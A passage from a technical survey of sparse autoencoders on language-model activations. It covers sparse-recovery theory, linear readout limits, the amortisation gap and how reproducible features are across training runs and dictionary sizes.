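The published values of R do not establish those bounds, because R is an average and the inequality depends on the smallest eigenvalue. With R = 0.183, the smallest singular value of 80 atoms could be anything from 0 to 0.98. If the eigenvalues were spread like those of a random matrix with the same R, the smallest singular value would be about 0.57 for the ordinary SAE and 0.66 for the penalised one. The bound excludes complete disagreement only above 0.63 for the ordinary SAE and 0.66 for the penalised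 one, so the first would fail and the second would be borderline (own arithmetic).

Anyone with the SAE could measure the smallest singular value for each union of two supports, since this requires only the eigenvalues of a matrix with at most 80 rows. The distribution of these values over many unions would be more useful than a single δ, because a near-duplicate pair of atoms would affect only the unions that contain both. A bound based on these measurements would apply to the unions checked, and to others only as far as the sample represents them. It would not cover a rival code whose support never occurs in the data.

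## Do average-case guarantees survive where worst-case ones fail?

Even a condition that covers only observed supports must account for the worst pair of them and for error in the most harmful direction. Average-case theory instead describes how well a decoder does on most sparse codes when the noise has no preferred direction. In the running example, this turns an uninformative bound into a fairly good one, provided that activations behave as the theory assumes.

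### Most sets of atoms are well conditioned

A random set of 128 atoms from a random dictionary in 4,096 dimensions typically has singular values between 0.82 and 1.18. At an error of 0.4, the two-code bound is then about 0.97, which rules out complete disagreement between the codes. The bound stops being informative when a set's smallest singular value is below 0.617. The worst set of 128 has a singular value of 0.60 or less, but fewer than one set in 10³⁷ falls below 0.617 (own arithmetic).

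Near-duplicate atoms also matter less on average. Even if every atom in the dictionary had one near-duplicate, fewer than 1% of random sets of 128 atoms would contain a near-duplicate pair (own arithmetic).

This alone does not make a typical code unique, because an alternative code need not use random atoms. It can use any of the 8 × 10²⁹⁴ possible supports that fits x. A useful average-case theorem therefore has to compare a typical code with all the alternatives.

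### The Donoho–Tanner transition

Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, make this comparison for basis pursuit without noise. They turn it into a question about geometry:

1. The codes whose absolute coefficients add up to at most 1 form a polytope in m dimensions, with a corner for each atom and each sign.
2. A choice of k atoms and their signs corresponds to one face of this polytope.
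3. The dictionary D maps the polytope into n dimensions. Some faces stay on the outside of the image, and others end up in its interior.
4. If a face stays on the outside, no other code with an equally small sum gives the same x, so basis pursuit recovers every code on that face. If the face ends up inside, some other code has a smaller sum.

For a Gaussian matrix, the proportion of faces that survive drops abruptly as k grows. When m is much larger than n, nearly all of them survive if

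n > 2k ln(m/n),

and a substantial share disappear if n is smaller. With half as many dimensions as atoms, where this approximation does not apply, Donoho and Tanner's exact calculation gives a limit of k = 0.385n for typical faces and 0.089n for all faces at once. As m/n grows, the ratio between the two limits approaches e, or about 2.7.

The approximation and the exact function both put the transition at k = 373 for a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions. The running example, with k = 64, is far below this and would need only about 900 dimensions. Restricting the decoder to non-negative coefficients raises the transition to about 420 (own arithmetic). The formula for all faces gives 153, but Donoho and Tanner show that it approaches the true limit from above, so the guarantee for every code ends at some k below 153.

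### How much noise reaches the code

A noisy version of the same problem also has a formula, derived in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010) for a Gaussian dictionary and Gaussian noise independent of the code. It gives the mean squared error of the version of basis pursuit that uses a penalty instead of a fixed tolerance, for the least favourable k-sparse code and the best penalty weight.

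The calculation starts with a single number. Suppose that we observe a coefficient through Gaussian noise of variance v, and at most a fraction k/m of coefficients differ from zero. A soft threshold sets small observations to zero and moves the others towards zero by τ√v. Let M be its worst-case mean squared error, divided by v, for the best τ. Then M is the minimum over τ of

(k/m)(1 + τ²) + (1 − k/m)[2(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − 2τφ(τ)],

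where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The first term comes from the active coefficients and the second from inactive ones that cross the threshold.

In the full problem, errors in the other coefficients act as extra noise on each one. We can see the effect from the iterative algorithm behind the formula:

1. Each coefficient is observed with variance v = σ² + (m/n) · MSE, where σ² is the noise variance per dimension and MSE is the mean squared error per coefficient.
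2. Thresholding gives MSE = M · v.
3. Solving the two equations gives MSE/σ² = M / (1 − Mm/n).

The error is finite as long as M is below n/m. When M reaches n/m, the interference from errors sustains itself and the formula diverges. This happens at exactly the same k as the Donoho–Tanner transition. According to *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011), noise sensitivity has a transition even when we do not fix the decoder in advance, and the measurement rate where it occurs depends only on the statistics of the input.

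In the running example, M is 0.00089 and n/m is 0.0041, so interference raises the variance by only 28%. The code's error is then 0.21, compared with a code length of 0.92. Replacing M with the cruder 2(k/m) ln(m/k) gives an error of 0.26. The table shows how the error grows with k at ε = 0.4 (own arithmetic).

| k | Error of the code | Error divided by the noise | Error as a share of code length |
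|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 11% |
| 64 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 23% |
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 35% |
| 200 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 52% |
| 300 | 0.88 | 2.2 | 97% |
| 350 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 186% |

A stability constant of 0.53 is below the best possible worst-case constant because most of the random noise points away from the atoms that matter. At k = 64, the result would still beat the zero guess even with up to 78% of the squared length unexplained. A random dictionary with the shape of the Pythia-160M SAE does nearly as well. Its transition is at about k = 180, and with 40 active atoms and that SAE's reconstruction error, the code's error would be 0.28 and its length 0.91 (own arithmetic).

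These numbers describe a limit in which n and m grow in proportion, and they do not guarantee anything about a particular matrix. Donoho and colleagues called their method a "formalism" because they had not proved all of it. They supported it with extensive simulations and cited a proof that the equations for the iterative algorithm are asymptotically correct for Gaussian matrices.

### Random supports on a fixed dictionary

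An SAE's dictionary is not Gaussian, so results that hold D fixed and treat only the support as random are more relevant. Tropp began this work on the conditioning of random subdictionaries. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) explains that the conditions in these results are less restrictive than a limit on coherence because they depend on how the cosines are distributed, so a few large ones do little harm.

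Well-conditioned supports are not enough for recovery here either. The 2013 paper adds a second condition, that the atoms in a typical support have only small inner products with the atoms outside it. If both conditions hold and the coefficients have random signs, basis pursuit is stable.

However, the explicit constants are disappointing. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) gives a theorem that requires, among other conditions, that k times the mean squared cosine stay below a limit. At k = 64, even the best possible dictionary of a million atoms exceeds this limit by a factor of about 100, and the theorem covers at most three active atoms (own arithmetic). The plain coherence theorem covers more than that for a random dictionary, so the average-case proofs are also very loose.

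Unlike worst-case isometry, the first condition is easy to check by sampling. If 300 randomly drawn supports are all well conditioned, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of all supports are poorly conditioned (own arithmetic).

Real supports are not uniformly random. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) notes that all earlier results of this kind assumed uniform supports, and extends them to two non-uniform distributions, one of which can describe signals where some atoms are certain to be active. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (2026) allows dictionaries with close pairs of atoms, but considers only supports that do not contain both members of a pair. This could suit an SAE that rarely activates two near-duplicates together. However, the result concerns the atoms within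 one support, and a rival code can still use the other member of a pair.

### Do language-model features meet the assumptions?

Uniform supports are the least realistic assumption. Features co-occur, and some narrow features are active only when a broader one is. If supports were uniform, a given pair of atoms would occur together on about four inputs in a billion. A narrow feature of average frequency occurs with its broader one about 16,000 times as often (own arithmetic). So a set of atoms that would almost never occur under uniform supports can be common in real inputs. If the atoms in such a set overlap, averaging over uniform supports gives too little weight to these common cases. The relevant average is over observed supports, and in the Pythia-160M SAE, atoms that compete on an input overlap more than random ones.

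An SAE's coefficients don't have random signs either. Suppose every pair of atoms had a cosine of 0.04. If 64 equal coefficients had random signs, their interference on an inactive atom would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.3 times one coefficient, but if they were all positive it would be 2.6 times (own arithmetic). The encoder's bias can subtract this interference if it is the same on every input, but not if it varies with the number and strength of the active features.

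The favourable figures depend largely on the noise being independent. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, one is active with a coefficient of 0.115, and we know the rest of the code. Replacing the active atom with the other moves the reconstruction by 0.051. Random noise of total length 0.4 has a typical size of only 0.006 in any one direction, so a decoder would confuse the two atoms about once in 50,000 inputs. At a cosine of 0.99, it would confuse them about once in ten inputs (own arithmetic). Under a worst-case error of 0.4, it could not distinguish the atoms in either pair.

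An SAE's error is partly predictable from the activation, but this doesn't settle whether average-case guarantees hold, because a predictable error can still be unrelated to the atoms. If the error consisted of missing features whose directions are unrelated to the active atoms, it would interfere with those atoms about as little as random noise does. If it lay in the span of the active atoms, even a decoder that knew which atoms were active would make an error of about 0.4, compared with 0.05 for random noise (own arithmetic). Errors caused by feature splitting or slightly wrong atoms are likely to be closer to the second case.

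The remaining assumption is that D is known. If each learned atom had a cosine of 0.9 with the corresponding true atom, and the deviations were unrelated, using the learned atoms with the true code would add an error of about 0.41 (own arithmetic), which is as large as the entire reconstruction error in the running example.

### What one linear map can read

Basis pursuit and related methods run a separate optimisation for each code, whereas an SAE encoder applies only one linear map and a threshold. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows how much the kind of decoder matters with an example in which two features share a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly if they are sparse enough, but every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

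Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, ask how many dimensions a linear readout needs. Each feature has a vector that represents it and a possibly different probe vector that reads it. The probes must recover every coefficient of every k-sparse code, with coefficients between −1 and 1, to within a fixed tolerance. Garg and colleagues prove that, for m features, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary. Non-linear decoding needs only about k log(m/k).

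Their upper bound uses each random atom as its own probe. If no two atoms have a cosine above the tolerance divided by k, the total interference stays within the tolerance. With the constants from their proof, a tolerance of 1/2 at k = 64 would take about 905,000 dimensions, almost as many as there are atoms (own arithmetic). For the lower bound, they show that in too few dimensions some probe must respond to many other features, and that enough of these responses have the same sign to add up to an error above the tolerance. They extend this bound to binary features read by a threshold, and conclude that a bias and a ReLU do not change it much.

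The lower bound has an unstated constant, and the version with a tolerance does not formally cover the running example, because it would require a tolerance above 1.1. For a tolerance below 1/2, we can derive an explicit limit. If we scale each probe so that its response to its own atom is 1, the tolerance keeps the sum of the absolute values of any k of its other responses below 1. The counting argument used earlier for cumulative coherence then shows that n must exceed m/(2 + m/k²).

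For k = 64 this requires at least 4,063 dimensions, just below the 4,096 available. For k = 65 it requires at least 4,190, so no linear readout of a million features can guarantee that tolerance, whatever the dictionary (own arithmetic).

This limit is also worst-case, and a single linear map does much better on typical codes. Suppose D is random and known, and the encoder takes the inner product of x with each atom. Each inner product equals the true coefficient plus interference and noise, which together are typically about 1/64 (0.016) in size. If 64 atoms are active with equal coefficients of 0.115, their inner products center on 0.115, while the largest among the million inactive atoms is about 0.075. Keeping the 64 largest would include a wrong feature on roughly two inputs in five, and almost never more than one (own arithmetic).

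A single linear map loses most weak features, those with coefficients below about 0.075, or two thirds of the average. A decoder that optimises the code removes most of the interference, which lowers this limit to about 0.034. For the least favourable code, using a soft threshold after one linear map raises the error from 0.21 to 0.47, which is still informative (own arithmetic).

Near-duplicates are harder for a single map to separate. If an atom with a coefficient of 0.115 is active, an inactive atom at a cosine of 0.9 to it has an inner product of about 0.10 with x, so it is usually among the top 64 too. A probe vector orthogonal to the near-duplicate avoids this, but it amplifies everything else by a factor of 2.3 (own arithmetic).

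### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code a trained encoder produces and the best code an optimiser could find. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for k of at least 2 this gap cannot be zero, even where the problem is solvable according to sparse recovery theory. For m inputs that each contain one feature, the correct codes form a diagonal matrix of rank m, but the encoder's outputs before the non-linearity have rank at most n. They argue that the non-linearity cannot correct this for all sparse codes. The theorem does not quantify the gap, so the gap could be negligible.

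The experiment measured the gap on data generated from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. The score was the average correlation between true and recovered features after the best matching.

- With the true codes given as training targets, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder.
- With the true dictionary given, optimising each code separately, starting from the SAE's output, scored highest.
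- With neither given, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and by about 10% on the dictionary.

O'Neill and Klindt also trained SAEs on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and 16,896 atoms. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder reduced the unexplained fraction from 6.2% to 5.1% at about 40 active atoms. This removes roughly a sixth of the error, similar to the improvement from a multistep encoder on Pythia-160M. They list as limitations that the synthetic features were uncorrelated and that the main experiments used SAEs with a penalty on the sum of coefficients, which is known to shrink the coefficients.

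### Wrong atoms or a weak encoder?

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possible causes. The experiments used noiseless data generated from random dictionaries with 50 to 10,000 atoms, always with more atoms than dimensions. During training, one chosen feature occurred only with features from one half of the set. In the test data, it occurred with features from the other half, so that an encoder that relied on combinations seen in training would fail.

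With the true dictionary, the iterative decoder FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size. The average correlation was at least 0.95 in this comparison, although the paper's conclusion gives 0.83 as the overall minimum. A classifier trained on these codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. These results agree with the average-case theory, and the data largely satisfy its assumptions, except for the withheld combinations.

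Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary barely improved recovery. The learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, and no recovery algorithm can compensate for that. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and updates to the atoms, did better at small sizes. With 100 atoms in 47 dimensions, its correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training inputs, while SAEs did not catch up even with more data. But it also performed poorly at larger sizes. With 5,000 atoms, its atoms had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and with 10,000 its code correlation was about 0.3.

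Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the dictionary, not the inference step. The encoder still matters because it influences which atoms training finds, though replacing it after training can't change those atoms. In O'Neill and Klindt's experiments, better encoders led to better dictionaries, and the multistep encoder that Nelson and colleagues trained from the start removed nearly all the error on synthetic data.

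Nobody can measure recovery directly on real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared classifiers trained on each method's codes for eight text-classification tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 atoms, average accuracies were 95.8% for dictionary learning with FISTA, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, they were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. These differences are small, and the tasks did not include withheld combinations of features. High accuracy does not require correct atoms, since the raw activations do almost as well without any dictionary.

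## How stable are trained autoencoders, compared with what the bounds allow?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may agree closely even though no theorem guarantees it. Researchers have tested this by training an SAE several times, or at several sizes, and matching the atoms. At errors around 0.4, the theorems about learned dictionaries don't limit how much two SAEs can disagree. Measurements therefore can't contradict the theorems, but they can show how much stability the theorems don't explain.

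### Runs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the two SAEs' atoms one-to-one with the highest possible average cosine, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

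Only 42% of the atoms were shared. The test is fairly lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46°, but chance does not explain the overlap. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given atom typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. Random atoms would match 42% of the time only if they all lay in a subspace of about 27 dimensions (own arithmetic).

Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's atoms had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Agreement between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. For an SAE with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the atoms were shared between seeds.

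Earlier reports were more favourable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier findings that more than 90% of atoms were shared on GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used a ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. In Paulo and Belrose's own comparison, SAEs of that type also agreed better than TopK ones. But architecture alone does not determine how much two runs agree. Nelson and colleagues report that Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK dictionaries stable too, as measured by the cosines of matched atoms. Song and colleagues also warned that an SAE with too little capacity may not be identifiable.

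The atoms that fail to reappear seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each atom has a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. Across several models, layers and sizes, the stable atoms carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable atoms individually had little effect and responded mostly to rare surface forms, but they were concentrated in subspaces that reappeared from run to run.

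The proofs by Garfinkle and Hillar and by Nelson and colleagues start with subspaces and intersect them to identify single atoms. In those terms, this pattern would mean that the subspaces match but their intersections do not isolate the same atoms.

### How far apart the codes are

Nelson and colleagues measured whether their Pythia-160M SAEs activate the same atoms on a given input, which matching the atoms alone does not show. They trained each variant with several seeds, matched the atoms with the Hungarian algorithm, and used the same matching to align the codes. The overlap of two supports is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either. The code difference is the distance between the codes divided by their average length.

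They also discarded the encoders and recomputed the codes from each dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit. The table's last column gives the two-code inequality's limit in the same units as the code difference, with δ set to √R, the lowest value the measurements of R allow (own arithmetic). AbsTopK is the variant that permits negative coefficients.

| SAE on Pythia-160M | Mean cosine of matched atoms | Support overlap, SAE encoder | Support overlap, matching pursuit | Code difference | Two-code limit, at least |
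|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| Same, with multistep encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.04 |

Two random dictionaries of this shape would have a mean matched cosine of roughly 0.13, and two random supports would have an overlap of 0.005 (own arithmetic). All four variants are far above these values.

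An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active atoms agree. If all coefficients were equal, replacing the other 17 would produce a code difference of 0.92, nearly twice the measured 0.49. The atoms that differ must therefore have relatively small coefficients. Together they can carry only about 12% of a code's squared length, or about 2% for AbsTopK (own arithmetic, treating all inputs alike). This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' findings on unstable atoms.

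The measured difference is about two fifths of the two-code limit for the TopK SAE and less than a fifth for AbsTopK. However, these measurements are averages over inputs, while the limit is for the worst-case input, so some inputs could come much closer to the limit.

The inequality also assumes that both codes use the same dictionary, but these runs have two. A mean cosine of 0.81 puts matched atoms about 0.61 apart. If their deviations are unrelated, using one SAE's code with the other's atoms shifts the reconstruction by about 0.56. The two reconstructions may already differ by 0.81, and adding this shift raises the limit on the difference between the codes from 1.18 to about 2.0. Two non-negative codes with no atom in common are only 1.41 apart (own arithmetic), so the adjusted inequality excludes nothing, even though the codes differ by only 0.49.

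The theorem of Nelson and colleagues implies that disagreement should vanish as the error does. On their noiseless synthetic data with random atoms, disagreement nearly vanished for the version with the penalty and the multistep encoder, which left only 0.1% unexplained. Its matched cosine was 0.999 and its support overlap was 0.997, compared with 0.61 and 0.11 for the TopK SAEs. On Pythia, the same version also had the lowest error of the four, but its atoms agreed least. However, ε fell only from 0.42 to 0.38, so this result hardly tests a claim about ε near zero. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to optimisation, and add that the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations adequately.

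### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues assume that a true dictionary exists, derive what SAEs should then have in common, and check whether they do. Their postulate of exact sparse combinations can be written as x = Az, where A has M unit-length atoms and z is non-negative and K-sparse. (M and K describe the true dictionary, and m and k describe a trained one.) A must also satisfy a lower isometry condition, σ_2K ≥ γ for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. This condition rules out near-duplicate atoms, but because there is no upper condition, atoms may share a component in a common direction.

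Their first theorem, on uniqueness, requires the true codes to be rich, meaning that for every set of K atoms, the codes on that set do not all fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. Suppose another dictionary also satisfies the lower isometry condition and reproduces every activation exactly. Its codes cannot all have fewer than K active atoms, and if it has the same M and K as A, it must be A up to the order of the atoms. If it has fewer than M atoms, at least one input's code must use 2K or more of them.

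Peng and colleagues illustrate the last part with an example about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for the pair instead of two. They would then need that word plus another for "no pavement" to describe a tree on its own, so the smaller vocabulary makes some descriptions longer.

Strictly, no finite collection of inputs satisfies the richness condition when K is 2 or more, because finitely many lines, one per code, contain all the codes (own arithmetic). The theorem also does not cover approximate reconstruction, which is what SAEs provide.

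The second theorem, the recovery principle, does allow for error. It concerns a dictionary with m < M atoms whose mean squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which a given true atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms outside the m most common. If every input has exactly K active atoms, no two atoms nearly always occur together, and the coefficients are well spread, then the trained dictionary recovers every atom with

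p ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some learned atom has a high cosine with the true one and is active on nearly the same inputs. A larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so it should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

The size of C follows from the proof:

1. Take a set of K true atoms that the trained dictionary reconstructs well, and consider a small ball of activations in their span.
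2. Find a learned atom that the best code uses everywhere in a smaller ball inside the first. Each such step shrinks the radius by a factor of 16K/γ.
3. After K steps, a single set of K learned atoms accounts for the whole of the last ball, so its span nearly coincides with that of the true atoms.
4. Intersect the matched spans to isolate single atoms.

For K = 64, the last ball has a radius below 10⁻¹⁹³ even with γ = 1. The permitted error scales with that radius raised to the power K + 2, which makes C larger than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰. Even for K = 2, C exceeds 10²¹ (own arithmetic). The theorem therefore does not guarantee recovering any atoms if real text ever activates one outside the m most common. Peng and colleagues call their guarantees fairly weak and report simulations in which SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms. They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and provide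 Lean verifications, but these do not make the constant small enough to be useful.

### Tests across sizes and training data

The tests used Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions), text-embedding models that produce one vector per text instead of one per token. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, on about 90 million texts. An atom persists if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE.

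In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73% of atoms persisted for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron. When features were instead compared by the inputs on which they were active, the figures were 60% and 66%. Raising k from 32 to 128 in the smaller SAE lowered persistence to 59% and 64%.

Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of agreement.

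| m | k | Atoms matched in a same-size SAE with another seed | Atoms matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54% | 48% |

Agreement between seeds falls as SAEs get larger. Paulo and Belrose found the same and concluded that SAEs diverge as they grow. But the number of matched atoms rises from 470 to 17,856. On the atomic theory, a larger SAE has the same common atoms as a smaller one plus a long tail of rare ones, and two runs differ in the tail. Consistent with this, in the three largest SAEs that could be tested, a feature's activation frequency predicted fairly well whether it persisted, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92 (0.5 would be chance).

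A second test compared SAEs with 16,384 atoms trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, matched at most 15% of its directions across the same collections, with a median of 1%. Eight of the ten pairs of collections have datasets in common, which may explain part of the agreement.

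The third prediction concerns hierarchies, such as words that begin with "a" and words that begin with "ab". Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle in which a narrow feature is active only when its broad one is. Dorrell's condition rules out separate atoms for such a pair, but it applies to SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients, while Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active atoms. In the tests, SAEs of the two largest sizes detected both broad and narrow categories best. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones, as predicted. They no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same k as the largest, so too small a k may have caused the disappearance.

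### Can a theory with useless constants be tested?

The argument for still using the theory is that it led researchers to look for unexpected patterns. Peng and colleagues predicted that many features would persist as SAEs grow, whereas the usual view was that features split into ever narrower ones. About 11,000 features, roughly 8% of each dictionary, also have closely correlated activations across the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs. These SAEs have different input dimensions, so their decoders could not have started from the same weights.

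Nelson and colleagues instead used theory to design a training penalty. On Pythia, the penalty raised the overlap between codes computed by matching pursuit from 0.40 to 0.47, so the dictionaries themselves determined the codes better. On the vision model DINOv2, it also raised the overlap between the codes produced by the SAEs' own encoders, from 0.52 to 0.59, but it did not improve this overlap on Pythia.

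The problem with this defence is that the tests could hardly have contradicted the theory. With C above 10¹³⁰⁰⁰, the recovery principle does not guarantee that any atoms persist, so a persistence of 5% would have been as compatible with it as 73%. The tests support the looser claim that common features persist more often than rare ones, but other explanations could account for that too. For example, training presents common features more often, and any method that learns them first would tend to find them at every size.

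There is also direct evidence that agreement can arise for reasons unrelated to true features. Another group had found that features matched well between adjacent layers in the Gemma Scope suite, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the suite had started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to those matches. In the Pythia table, the AbsTopK encoders agree on more atoms (0.63) than matching pursuit does on the same dictionaries (0.40). Nelson and colleagues point out that a solver should use a well-conditioned dictionary at least as well as an encoder does. The additional agreement must then come from how the encoders choose atoms, and similar training could make those choices alike.

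Similarly, in the seed comparison by Peng and colleagues, 470 of 512 atoms matched across seeds but only 303 persisted in larger SAEs, so at least a third of the matched atoms had no lasting counterpart there (own arithmetic). Peng and colleagues explain such atoms as "molecules", mixtures of true atoms that a small SAE learns because they take less space. One feature in their 4,096-atom SAE responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. If that explanation is right, two runs can agree on an atom that is not a true feature.

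A good interpretation also does not show that a feature is reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's atoms responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its cosine similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Usefulness does not show reproducibility either. The four Pythia variants identified known concepts with accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9%, although their support overlaps ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

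Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as necessary but not sufficient for finding the true features. Paulo and Belrose go further and regard an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations. Under either view, the agreement need not be an artefact. The synthetic tests count against a purely mechanical explanation, because the same TopK recipe produced a matched cosine of 0.81 on Pythia but only 0.61 on random atoms.

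The available baselines cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The random-direction baseline rules out chance, and the PCA baseline shows that similar covariance is not enough, but neither involves training an SAE. A better control would be to train pairs of SAEs on the activations of an untrained network, or on vectors with the same covariance as real activations but no sparse structure. If those pairs also shared 40% of their atoms, a similar figure on real activations would not be evidence of features in the model.
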